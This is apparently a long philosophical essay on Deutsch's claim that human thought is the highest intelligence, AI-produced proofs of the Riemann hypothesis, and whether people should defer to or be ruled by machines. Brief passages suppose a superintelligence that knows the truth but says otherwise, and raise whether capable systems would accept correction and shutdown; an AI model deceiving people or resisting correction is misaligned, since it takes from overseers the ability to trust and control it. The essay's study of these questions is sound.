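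Some critics based their case on a single type of mistake. One cited the statistician Gary Smith, who asked chatbots to draw a possum and label parts of its body. The chatbots drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The critic inferred that the models know text but not the world. Someone else replied that developers had added vision to these models as a separate component, and that the fault was probably a fixable engineering problem. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, the possum test shows little more than that the models were bad at labelling pictures.

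Hassabis thinks that human intelligence is general but that AI doesn't yet match it. Todd reports that Hassabis said early in 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Hassabis and Chen's group both compare machines with people, so their disagreement is about how much a machine can lack and still count as AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question itself and objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI. If general intelligence comes in degrees, apes have some of it and chatbots probably do too, but to say that AGI has arrived, one must also say how much is enough.

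## Whether human thinking is the highest form of intelligence

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computing, believes that no mind could surpass ours except in speed and memory. His argument is the strongest for the claim that human thinking is the highest form of intelligence, and it doesn't rely on anything special about human bodies. Siskin writes in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* that Deutsch expects people to build machines that think in the full sense, and that he regards such machines as people. So on his view, machines may one day equal human thinking.

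### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch gave the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and went over it again in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can create explanations. They guess how something works and then criticise their guesses.
2. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
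3. A human brain is a universal computer, and people can add to its speed and memory with tools, from pencil and paper to machines that nobody has invented yet.
4. Any other mind is also a computer running some program.
5. So people could run whatever program lets another mind grasp an explanation. No explanation is beyond us in principle, and other minds can be ahead only in speed and memory.

Deutsch's book illustrates universality with numerals. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get larger, but the digits 0 to 9 are enough to write any whole number. Another system might be quicker to write, but it could not represent a whole number that these digits can't.

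Turing proved in 1936 that universal computers are possible, and that no computer can answer certain questions, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. If physics allowed a device that could answer them, a creature with one in its head could do something our brains can't, and it would not be a computer in Turing's sense. Nobody knows of such a device, and Deutsch could reply that if physics allows one, people could build it too. He told Patel that we could understand laws of physics containing a function that nobody can compute, by writing f(x) in the equations and studying its properties without working out its values.

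Deutsch's argument also requires the ability to create explanations to be all or nothing, since otherwise another mind might have more of it than humans do. Patel asked him about a cat that works out on its own, without seeing it done, that it can open a door by jumping on the handle. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with new surroundings, and that no creativity is involved. Similarly, a wolf chasing a rabbit runs past trees it has never seen, and another wolf would do the same in its place. Deutsch thinks that telling a story round a campfire takes less sophisticated programming but real creativity. He may be right about the cat, and there may be a threshold between cats and storytellers, but minds above that threshold could still differ in how well they invent explanations, just as people who can write numbers differ in how good they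 are at arithmetic.

### Running a program and understanding it

The argument moves from what people can compute to what they can understand, but a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who answers letters in Mandarin by looking up each reply in a huge rule book need not know a word of the language. In the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one participant says that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, whose values soon become far too long to write down, but would still have no idea what to make of the result. Another says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic correctly, but not why anyone would want to. Deutsch's own example of the function f(x) supports them, because it is a case of understanding something without being able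 to compute it, and the reverse is presumably possible too.

Deutsch likes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A critic in the discussion replies that any understanding that depends on the pencil belongs to the person and the pencil together. That seems right for a calculation too long to follow, but less so for one the person can check and use in her own reasoning.

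Deutsch could say that he means something more ambitious than following rules by hand. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because their brains suit those ideas and ours don't. Deutsch answers that any special part of a brain is still a computer, so an artificial device could do the same job. A person born without the part needed for mathematical insight, or for love, could gain the ability by having the device fitted.

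But the same reasoning applies to apes. Deutsch told Patel that intricate enough changes to an ape's neurons could in principle give it a fully human intellect. If rewiring is allowed, an ape's thinking has no limits in principle either, and the argument no longer shows anything distinctive about people. If rewiring isn't allowed, we need another reason to believe that people as they are can understand everything.

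Deutsch's best reply is that the ape would need somebody else to install the new program, whereas people acquire new ways of thinking by their own efforts. This difference is real, but it makes the argument depend on the claim that human learning and invention can reach every explanation, which the theory of computation doesn't prove. A home computer from 1985 was as universal as a brain, but it never taught itself anything. The success of science gives the claim some support, but the history of science contains only the explanations that people have found, and it would look the same if there were others we could never find.

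Patel also asked whether everyone can understand what the cleverest people can, given that more than a fifth of American adults struggle with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, the obstacles are culture and motivation. He gave the examples of his friend Brett Hall, who will never speak Mandarin because he doesn't want to enough, and of his own relatives, who quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak once they were forced to emigrate. The comparison with languages favors his view, because ordinary people of every kind learn languages, but nobody has shown that they could all learn quantum computing.

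### What can be done in principle

Even if no explanation is beyond us in principle, some may take longer than anyone has. Deutsch accepts that some problems of finding the shortest route between cities would take people longer than the lifetime of the universe to solve, but he counts these as limits of speed. If we ignore speed, though, very stupid systems are equal to very clever ones. A program could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and use a proof checker to see whether each one proves a given theorem. It would eventually find every proof that exists, so in principle it is as good at finding proofs as any mathematician. In practice, it would be far too slow to find long proofs, because an alphabet of fifty symbols gives about 10^170 strings that are only a hundred symbols long, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

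The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is a less extreme example. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a rewriting that Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted five days later. It comes in a compact edition and a readable one, and proves exactly the same theorems. For comparison, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the makers of a different Lean library, which checks the hypothesis only up to a height of 10^8, meaning that it covers a finite stretch of the infinite line the hypothesis is about. If someone reads for eight hours every day and spends ten seconds on each line, the reading times are:

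| Lean code | Lines | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | 17 million | 16 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 104 days |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 26 days |
| Check up to height 10^8 | 240 million | 228 years |

The time needed to read proofs of the same theorems fell from sixteen years to less than a month, so the original length was a poor measure of how hard the mathematics is. Landymore reports that Alpöge bet that most of what he had put in was unnecessary. The longest item in the table is an impressive feat of engineering but the least interesting mathematically, and no mathematician doubted its result. It would take more than two lifetimes to read because it contains a great deal of routine checking, not because its ideas are too deep for people.

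Short proofs aren't always easier to understand. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, but a reader who wanted to learn something would probably do better to spend the extra 78 days on it. Someone who checked every line of the compact edition might still not be able to explain why the theorem holds. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

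People can also understand much of a proof without reading most of its lines. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first stage, which is the hard one, shows that certain sums over the prime numbers can't get too large. The second shows that any exception to the hypothesis on one side of the critical line would make those sums too large, so there are none, and the third uses a symmetry to rule out exceptions on the other side. The first stage uses chains of about √x operations called theta lifts, where x is how far along the number line the sum goes. When x is a trillion, the chain has about a million links. A mathematician who understands how one link leads to the next doesn't need to work through them all by hand, which no person could do.

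A proof can be too long to read in a lifetime without being too difficult to understand. One ten times as long as Alpöge's would take 162 years to read, but it need not contain any idea that the reader couldn't grasp. This supports Deutsch's conclusion, but it also shows that his conclusion guarantees little in practice, because a proof that nobody has time to understand is no more useful to people than one that nobody is able to understand.

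### Ideas that people may be unable to form

Colin McGinn, a British philosopher, thinks there are probably truths we could never understand, however long we had. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that theory. He observes that monkeys can understand some things that rats can't, and that humans can understand some things that monkeys can't. He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain why water boils, though it might well notice that boiling needed explaining. The physical world would always puzzle it, and it might wrongly conclude that the world itself was mysterious when the limits were its own.

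McGinn believes that we are in this position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how experiences arise, and argues that we can't discover it by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that if we fully understood how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes, we would know what that experience is like. But people can apparently form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves, so we can't grasp at least one theory of how a brain produces experience.

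The argument about bats assumes that explaining an experience requires knowing how it feels, which one could deny. A doctor who has never had a migraine can still learn what causes them. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the closure thesis is an intuition rather than a proper argument, and says McGinn acknowledges this. The reply *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure* makes a more useful distinction. People may be unable to find a theory intuitive but still be able to state, test and use it, as physicists do with quantum mechanics.

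McGinn also mentions a case that counts against him. John Locke believed that our ideas of matter were tied so closely to perception that we could never have a true science of matter, and McGinn accepts that Locke now seems to have been wrong. People got round the limits of their senses with instruments, analogies and mathematics. Deutsch would add that anyone can call a problem insoluble, so we shouldn't believe it without an explanation of why. We have such an explanation for questions that mathematicians have proved undecidable, but not for consciousness. This is a good reply to McGinn's claim about consciousness, but a weaker one to his more general point that the human mind must work on some principles or other, and that it would be a substantial discovery if those principles let us solve every problem. Deutsch claims that they do, so he also needs to explain why.

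The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert considers ideas so far beyond us that we wouldn't notice they were missing. In an excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, he suspects that his dog can't imagine that its food comes in a can made from processed rocks, or that the white lines in the sky come from machines made of the same material. The dog isn't puzzled, because it doesn't know there is a question. Wolpert (2022) asks whether human mathematics might be limited in a similar way, since people formulate it in human language. If so, more mathematics might only extend the kinds of thinking we are already capable of.

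Deutsch can answer that the dog lacks language, which lets people describe things they have never encountered, including the possibility that they are missing something. But Nagel's imaginary species of permanent nine-year-olds could do that too and still never understand relativity. Wolpert has described a possibility without showing that it is real. Deutsch's argument was meant to rule that possibility out, but it does so only if being able to run a program is enough for understanding.

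### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a system could be far more intelligent than people. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Deutsch can accept the first two, because they only add resources, but he has to deny that the third is possible.

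Deutsch and Bostrom disagree about whether anything could be qualitatively smarter than people, so the term "qualitatively smarter" can't settle which of them is right. Bostrom pointed to other animals, whose disadvantages compared with people go beyond slowness and small groups. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still not invent chemistry. Deutsch would agree, but he thinks people have crossed the only threshold there is. The example shows a difference in quality between chimpanzees and people, but leaves open whether anything could surpass people in the same way.

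One could try to define quality by a test that both sides would accept. A machine would be better in quality, not just faster, if it could do something that a group of people couldn't do even if they had unlimited time and paper and never died or got bored. But the group could build the machine and ask it, a problem that Genewein and colleagues also had to deal with. Bostrom recognised this and said that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. So the test would have to forbid the group from building better minds.

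The definition then leaves open whether any machine would pass, but giving people unlimited time creates another problem. They could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, and find any proof by listing strings of symbols. Brute force is enough whenever people can recognise a right answer when they see it, so differences in quality would disappear. A machine could therefore pass only on problems where people can't recognise the right answer, and people couldn't mark the test on those problems.

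A definition of quality that limits resources is more practical. A machine's thinking would be of higher quality than people's in a subject if it found better ideas with the same time, information and computing power. In chess, for example, a master beats a beginner while considering far fewer moves, because she considers better ones. This definition is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency. Quality in this sense comes in degrees, and nothing in Deutsch's argument implies that people have the highest possible. Suppose a machine, by asking better questions, took a week to reach an idea that would have taken humanity ten thousand years. Deutsch could still say, perhaps correctly, that people would have reached it eventually, but that would be a strange reason to call human thinking the highest form of intelligence.

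### Intelligence as an evolutionary strategy

Another objection to ranking human-like intelligence highest is that its value for survival is unproven, as Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million with little change in form. The animals that survived the mass extinction 66 million years ago tended to be small, able to eat many kinds of food, and able to shelter underground or in water. Larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction today because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Klotz also thinks that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it, since people have invented nuclear weapons and may engineer pandemics.

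Some of these comparisons are unfair. Klotz compares a single species with whole lineages, and our own lineage of backboned animals is also hundreds of millions of years old. The mass extinctions are a poor test of general intelligence because no species that had it existed at the time. Klotz accepts that a sufficiently intelligent species might deflect an asteroid, but calls this speculative. He also reports contrary evidence that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given year.

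The claim that human thinking is the highest kind ranks minds by what they can understand, so the long survival of horseshoe crabs doesn't count against it. Klotz himself says that survival isn't the only kind of value and that understanding and moral reasoning may be worth having for their own sake. His evidence does count against the argument that human thinking must be the highest kind because evolution was progressing towards it.

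Biology also gives a reason to expect that better thinkers than humans are possible. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses around 20 per cent of its resting energy. Evolution favoured brains whose benefits for finding food and raising offspring outweighed the energy they used, and there is no reason to think such brains are the best for understanding physics. A data centre isn't limited by the food a body can find or the size of a birth canal. This alone shows only that machines could have more resources, which Deutsch already allows. But evolution selected our ways of forming ideas under the same pressures, so it would be surprising if they were the best possible.

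### What mathematics in 2026 shows

Mathematics is where machines have come closest to testing the claim that human thinking is the highest form of intelligence. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". This is reasonable as a claim about performance. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, but he said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

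Expert forecasts of what machines could do were badly wrong. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics as far as anyone can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, which was to search further ahead than any person could.

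If Zador is right, Deutsch can say that the machine won by speed and memory. The physicist Adam Frank (2026) made the related point in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that, for earlier results, people had given the machines both the problems and the history of work on them. But human mathematicians also get their problems and methods from other people. And when a person solves a famous problem by combining known methods in a new way, we don't usually attribute the solution to a good memory.

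The results are harder to reconcile with another of Deutsch's claims, made in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), that thinking consists of speculation and criticism and that no computer program could do it. A system that finds a long proof has to try out ideas and discard the ones that fail, which looks like speculation and criticism of at least a limited kind. Deutsch could reply that finding a proof isn't the same as creating an explanation. He should then say what a machine would have to do to change his mind, or he will be open to the complaint in Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) about people who name a new test each time AI passes the old one. However, if machines have begun to create explanations, that wouldn't refute his main argument, because he always thought they could join us at the top.

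The new proofs also haven't turned out to contain anything that people can't grasp. Many are very hard to read, but that may be mostly because they are badly written. Another post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a report that most of the papers in OpenAI's October release were hard even for experts, and that Claude produced a better-written version of one when asked. People are already writing explanations of the Riemann proof, although these have gaps. Rubinstein's guide, written with AI help, has reached 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved.

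The evidence against the claim that human thinking is the highest kind of intelligence would be stronger if machines successfully used a theory and could teach it to one another, but no person could learn to apply it to a new case even after decades of explanation. Nothing like that has happened. Even if it did, Deutsch could say that people needed more time or better tools. He told Patel that no experiment could prove his view wrong, because it is a philosophical theory. By the same reasoning, he can't treat people's success in following a machine's proof as confirmation.

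## Whether the human standard implies deference to machines

Suppose Deutsch is wrong and machines come to outthink people in every respect. It may then seem that people should believe what machines tell them, or even do what machines say. *Epistemic deference* means giving someone else's judgement special weight in deciding what to believe, and one argument for giving it to machines goes like this:

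1. Human thinking sets a single scale of intelligence.
2. Machines rank above us on that scale, or will.
3. One should defer to whatever ranks higher.
4. So people should defer to machines.

The argument combines views that different people hold. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, write in *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* that AI displaces humans from the "apex of intelligence", which implies that intelligence is something like a scale. Many researchers expect machines to overtake us. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers whose median estimate for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was 2047. Bostrom comes closest to the premise about deferring. According to EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, he holds that a superintelligence's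 beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible.

A single scale of intelligence is doubtful because no set of weights for combining different abilities is correct. The claim that human thinking "sets" the scale is also unclear, because it could mean two things. Human thinking could define intelligence as a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre until 1960. Nothing could be more exactly a metre long than that bar, and likewise machines could never rank above humans, because any departure from human thinking would be a fault. Alternatively, human ability could be only a unit of measurement, as the king's foot was. Machines could then exceed it, but exceeding a unit does not make something an authority. The human standard therefore does not imply deference in either sense, and the argument for deference depends on the premise that one should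 defer to whatever ranks higher.

That premise is false as it stands. A chemist with a Nobel Prize may be more intelligent than her plumber by any measure, but he shouldn't defer to her about the boiler. Similarly, someone could reasonably trust a current AI model with a step in a proof but not with counting the coffee mugs in a picture. Bostrom's version is better because it is about true beliefs, but people receive a machine's statements rather than its beliefs, and a superintelligence might know the truth and say something else. A definition quoted in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) accounts for both problems. Under it, an authority for a particular person in a particular domain must be much better placed in that domain and "able, and prepared" to help that person reach her goals.

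A more plausible premise is that we should give special weight to a source on questions where we have good evidence that it is honest and more reliable than we are. This premise doesn't refer to human thinking, and we can apply it without knowing whether machines rank above us overall.

### Calculators and weather models

Someone might also argue, in the opposite direction, that if machine intelligence is merely different from ours, it doesn't rank above us and we owe it no deference. Tobias Rees, a philosopher who founded an AI studio, may seem to encourage this in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*. When asked whether AI could be smarter than us, he prefers to ask whether people and AI can be "smarter together". But he also says AI can find patterns in data where people see nothing, which is a reason to listen to it.

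If a shopkeeper multiplies 312 by 48 in her head and gets 14,676, but her calculator shows 14,976, she should believe the calculator, even though it has no general intelligence and doesn't multiply the way she does. She can still use a rough estimate to catch typing errors. If the calculator showed 149.76, she should suspect that she had typed 3.12, because 300 times 50 is 15,000.

A weather model calculates how the temperature, pressure and moisture of the air will change across a grid covering the globe. Suppose it gives an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and a builder looking at a clear sky wants to pour concrete. He should go by the model if it has rained on about 80 per cent of the days for which the model gave that figure. But a farmer who knows that fog collects in her valley, which is too narrow for the model's grid to represent, should trust herself about the fog. In each case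 the right choice depends on which source is more reliable on that question, not on whether the source thinks like a person.

Likeness to people can still matter as evidence of a machine's reliability, because an unfamiliar system's errors are harder to anticipate than a human bookkeeper's. This is a reason to require a longer track record before deferring to the machine, but a long enough record would be sufficient.

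Some philosophers would say that the shopkeeper relies on her calculator without deferring to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* contrasts two views of authority. The first requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons, while the second requires only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. The difference matters if deference is something we owe. Someone who ignores an experienced colleague's warning may wrong the colleague as well as make a mistake, but ignoring a calculator wrongs nobody. Perhaps we therefore owe machines no deference in the sense of respect, though the shopkeeper should still correct her sum. A further question is whether a reliable source's judgement should replace one's own reasons or be weighed with them.

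### Deferring about values

Suppose a hospital has to choose whether to give kidneys to the patients who have waited longest or to those who would live longest with a transplant. If a machine can predict survival better than any doctor, the hospital should use its predictions. But the hospital cannot learn from any prediction of survival how many extra years of life would justify making someone else wait.

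Machines might have something to teach us about values. In *Democratic Authority*, a defence of democracy, Estlund (2007) points out that most people accept moral truths in at least a minimal sense. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. If there are such truths, a machine might know more of them than we do.

It is hard to test whether a machine's moral judgements are better than ours. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather, but we can check a machine's moral judgements only against other moral judgements, which help least where the machine disagrees with us. Even if people had often rejected its advice and later come to agree with it, this would not show that the advice was good, because a machine that was merely persuasive would have the same record. So there is good reason to be more cautious about deferring to machines on values than on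 facts, and the same reason would apply to a human moral adviser.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which humans would lose a great deal by deferring about values. In *The Human Prejudice*, benevolent and reasonable aliens arrive who have run peaceful societies much more successfully than we have. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people want to collaborate and others want to resist. Williams thought that anyone who accepted only principles shared by all rational beings might have to collaborate, perhaps even if the aliens decided that this part of the universe would be better without us. The resisters can appeal to loyalty to their species, which he regarded as an ethical idea that people already use whenever they give someone special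 consideration for being human.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is as arbitrary as race, since it is only a matter of genes or of who can breed with whom. He thinks we wouldn't much care if we discovered that half the population was made of silicon. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) replies that we would still regard those people as human in the everyday sense, so the example shows only that the biologist's category is unimportant. This answers Savulescu's example, but Grau doesn't try to settle how much being human should count. Loyalty to a group is a reason to protect its way of life, but not always a sufficient one, since slave owners also had a way of life that outsiders wanted to end. The resisters may be right to refuse to let aliens manage them wholesale, but they should still listen if the aliens give good reasons for objecting to a particular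 prejudice.

### The right to decide

Even if a machine knew all the relevant facts and values, it would not follow that it should be in charge. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has this power because she knows best, and he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows much more about medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

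Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, defines *epistocracy* as rule by those who know best. As *Estlund on Epistocracy* explains, many democrats oppose it by denying that political questions have true answers, or that only a few people know them. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead disputes that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers the principle that whoever knows best may make the laws and enforce them. Under that principle, whether Catholics had a right to rule would depend only on whether Catholicism was correct.

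Estlund proposes that a claim to rule must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. So even if the pope knows God's will, a government may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Accuracy still matters, as it does in a jury trial. A jailer who disagrees with a verdict should still hold the prisoner, partly because trials tend to convict the guilty. He would have much less reason to do so if courts decided cases by tossing a coin. Estlund thinks democracy is better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures that meet his test of acceptability.

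Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory claim to rule than "because there are more of us". He also thinks that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. His objection has some force, because the result depends heavily on which views count as qualified, and a democrat could count every objection to rule by experts as qualified. The medical example avoids this problem because a patient can refuse an operation while fully accepting that the surgeon knows best.

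The test of acceptability may also be easier for machines to pass than for human experts. Estlund worried that educated people might share some hidden bias, and that reasonable citizens could suspect one even if it wasn't there. Thorough testing might remove that suspicion about a machine. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to be right than any humans, individually or collectively. He objects instead that such rule would give a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. If a machine had abolished slavery, for instance, the citizens could not have taken credit for it. But the slaves would surely have preferred an earlier abolition by machine to a later one by vote, so this objection is weak where waiting for people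 to act would do serious harm.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, as Rost explains, held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People needn't understand its reasoning as long as they can assess its record. On this view, a machine could have authority over pilots if it routed aircraft more safely than any human controller. Rost notes that a machine may not meet Raz's condition if it is so far beyond people that they can't independently judge its performance.

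The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity to interfere arbitrarily, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By the same reasoning, a benevolent machine ruler would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions, even if its record were excellent. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the concern that deference would become blind in such a case, and the question of who would be qualified to resist a judgement "deemed superintelligent". But a patient needs no medical qualifications to refuse surgery, because he can refuse without disputing the diagnosis. Citizens could likewise accept a machine's forecasts and still vote against its plan.

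That answer assumes people can enforce their refusal. Rost argues that a permanent gap in ability would create a problem of domination that better institutions alone could not solve, and that political philosophers would need a new theory. This may be too pessimistic, since a patient can dismiss a surgeon without knowing any surgery. Whether people could dismiss a machine depends on whether engineers can make a very capable system accept correction and shutdown, which Rost describes as an open research question.

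### Understanding for oneself

Rees gives a different reason why people can't leave all their thinking to machines. He says AI "cannot be smart for me". He argues that people have to find their way through life by their own thinking, so they need their own experiences and insights. A machine can supply information and take part in a person's reflection, but the person still has to make sense of the result.

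One objection is that people manage well without understanding most of what they depend on. Few of us, for example, could explain how we know the distance to the Sun. Rees could reply that he is concerned with the understanding a person needs to live her own life. If a machine correctly told a woman to leave her job, she might be better off for obeying, but she would not know what to look for in the next one. On this reading, Rees claims that deference can give people a correct answer without the ability to use it elsewhere.

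The same is true of deferring to other people. A teacher can't understand algebra for a pupil, and nobody concludes from this that the teacher's intelligence lacks something. So Rees's claim doesn't distinguish human from machine intelligence, although he presents it as a dimension of human smartness that AI seems to lack.

His hopes for the future are also hard to reconcile with it. He looks forward to a symbiosis in which people think thoughts they couldn't think without AI, and "no one can say where humans end and AI begins". In that case, nobody could say whether an insight was the person's own or the machine's. Rees insists that he doesn't mean outsourcing our thinking until we can barely decide anything for ourselves. But to tell the two situations apart, we would have to know what the person could still do alone, which requires the boundary he expects to disappear.

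### Neither at the centre

In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) ask what people should think of their own intellectual work if machines match or exceed experts in all practical respects. Tanya Klowden studies art, and Terence Tao is the mathematician whose forecast about the Riemann hypothesis proved too cautious. In March 2026 they wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI. Machines have advanced a great deal since then, so their question is now more pressing.

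They describe three responses that they consider too extreme:

- *Retreat to technique.* Mathematicians could treat their subject as the manipulation of symbols by precise rules, and artists could work to a client's specification. It would then make no difference whether a person or a machine did the work. But this gives no guidance on which questions are worth pursuing or how to motivate students.
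- *A permanent special status for humans.* People could insist that machines will always lack true understanding, whatever they do. Klowden and Tao compare this to the "god of the gaps", because the list of things that only humans can do keeps getting shorter. They add that people also guess and memorise, but that we judge machines more harshly for it.
- *Complete replacement.* Some enthusiasts expect AI to supersede all human cognitive abilities and think that discussing the value of human contributions will become pointless. Klowden and Tao warn that people might then lose the ability to monitor, control or even understand the machines running their civilisation.

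Someone who favours complete replacement accepts that people should defer to machines about everything. Klowden and Tao think chess shows that people don't have to defer to machines just because machines outplay them. No grandmaster has been able to beat the best programs for decades, yet people still play chess and argue about what makes it worth playing.

Klowden and Tao prefer what they call a Copernican view. People once believed that the Earth was the fixed centre of the universe and different in nature from everything else in it. Astronomers then found that it is one planet among many, subject to the same laws. Klowden and Tao think that we have given human intelligence a similar place in our picture of the mind, and that we should now accept that human and artificial intelligence belong to one category, though they differ in many ways and neither is at its centre. We can still put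 human concerns first, just as we can care more about the Earth's problems than about those of other planets, while accepting that other planets would matter as much to their own inhabitants.

Williams's essay supports the last step. He argued that people who favour human beings need only believe that humans are "more important to us", not that they have any special importance to the universe. He also thought it was a muddle to feel that human activities are absurd because they fail a test of cosmic significance, since there is no such test.

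The comparison with astronomy is less helpful on deference. Jupiter has more than 300 times the mass of the Earth, though neither is the centre of the universe. We can still make such comparisons after giving up the idea of a centre, so a machine might belong to the same category as people and be far better at mathematics. Someone with a Copernican view can therefore defer to it about mathematics as readily as anyone else.

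Williams thought that the only moral question about our relations with other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask us to justify ourselves. He said that anyone who thought the same about intelligent aliens would seriously underestimate the problem. Chatbots can already produce text that asks us to justify ourselves, but it is unclear whether they have any interests. If they have none, putting human concerns first does them no injustice. If future systems do have interests, saying that humans matter more to us will not settle how to weigh those interests against ours.

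The astronomical comparison offers no guidance about control, because one planet can't take over the running of another. For the medium term, Klowden and Tao suggest letting AI review human work freely, but trusting it to create new work only as far as people or automatic checkers can verify the result. They accept that this way of managing risk would become obsolete once machines matched experts in every practical respect. Their reasons for putting human concerns first would still hold then, but people would need some way to make sure that the machines also put those concerns first.

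### A fourth decentering

Cambria and his co-authors use the same history to make a somewhat different point. In 1917 Sigmund Freud listed three blows to human self-love. Copernicus had removed us from the centre of the universe, Darwin had shown we were one species among others, and Freud believed he had shown that the conscious self does not control the mind. Cambria and colleagues add AI as a fourth blow, which they call cognitive decentering. They think it will be more disruptive than the others because it affects people's everyday work and intelligence is closely tied to identity and social authority.

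Klowden and Tao want to stop arguing about who is at the centre, while Cambria and colleagues write mostly about humans losing their position at the top. In the medieval picture of the universe, the Earth was at the centre because heavy matter sank there, and the more perfect heavens were above it, so being at the centre did not mean being at the top. Losing the top position suggests that humans have been overtaken on a single scale. Cambria and colleagues describe humans as displaced from "intellectual and problem-solving superiority", yet say that they avoid claims that AI has broad "cognitive superiority" and mean only strong performance on particular tasks. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, but it justifies saying only that humans have lost first place at some tasks.

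They also describe two defensive reactions to AI: dismissing it as a mere tool and imagining it as a rival that will take control. Rees similarly traces doubts about whether AI is really intelligent to nostalgia for human exceptionalism. Some people probably do have these motives, but fear or nostalgia isn't evidence against their arguments. The history doesn't settle the matter either, because people accepted Copernicus and Darwin because of astronomical and biological evidence, and a claim about AI needs its own evidence.

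Cambria and colleagues do not conclude that people should defer to machines. They say that human dignity need not depend on thinking better than machines, and they treat deference as something to measure, since people can defer too much or too little. They propose comparing the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and following users for long enough to see whether they lose skills. They also want to test whether a machine's explanations help people check its answers or only make them more willing to agree. If a doctor accepts more of a machine's correct diagnoses after reading its explanations, but also more of its wrong ones, the explanations haven't benefited her.

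## How much weight to give a machine's judgement

A doctor looks at a scan and thinks it is clear, but a program with a better record than hers classifies it as showing a tumour. She could accept the program's classification in place of her own opinion, or treat it as one strong piece of evidence to weigh with what she saw. Philosophers have long argued about the same choice for a layperson who disagrees with a human expert.

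### Whether a machine can be an authority

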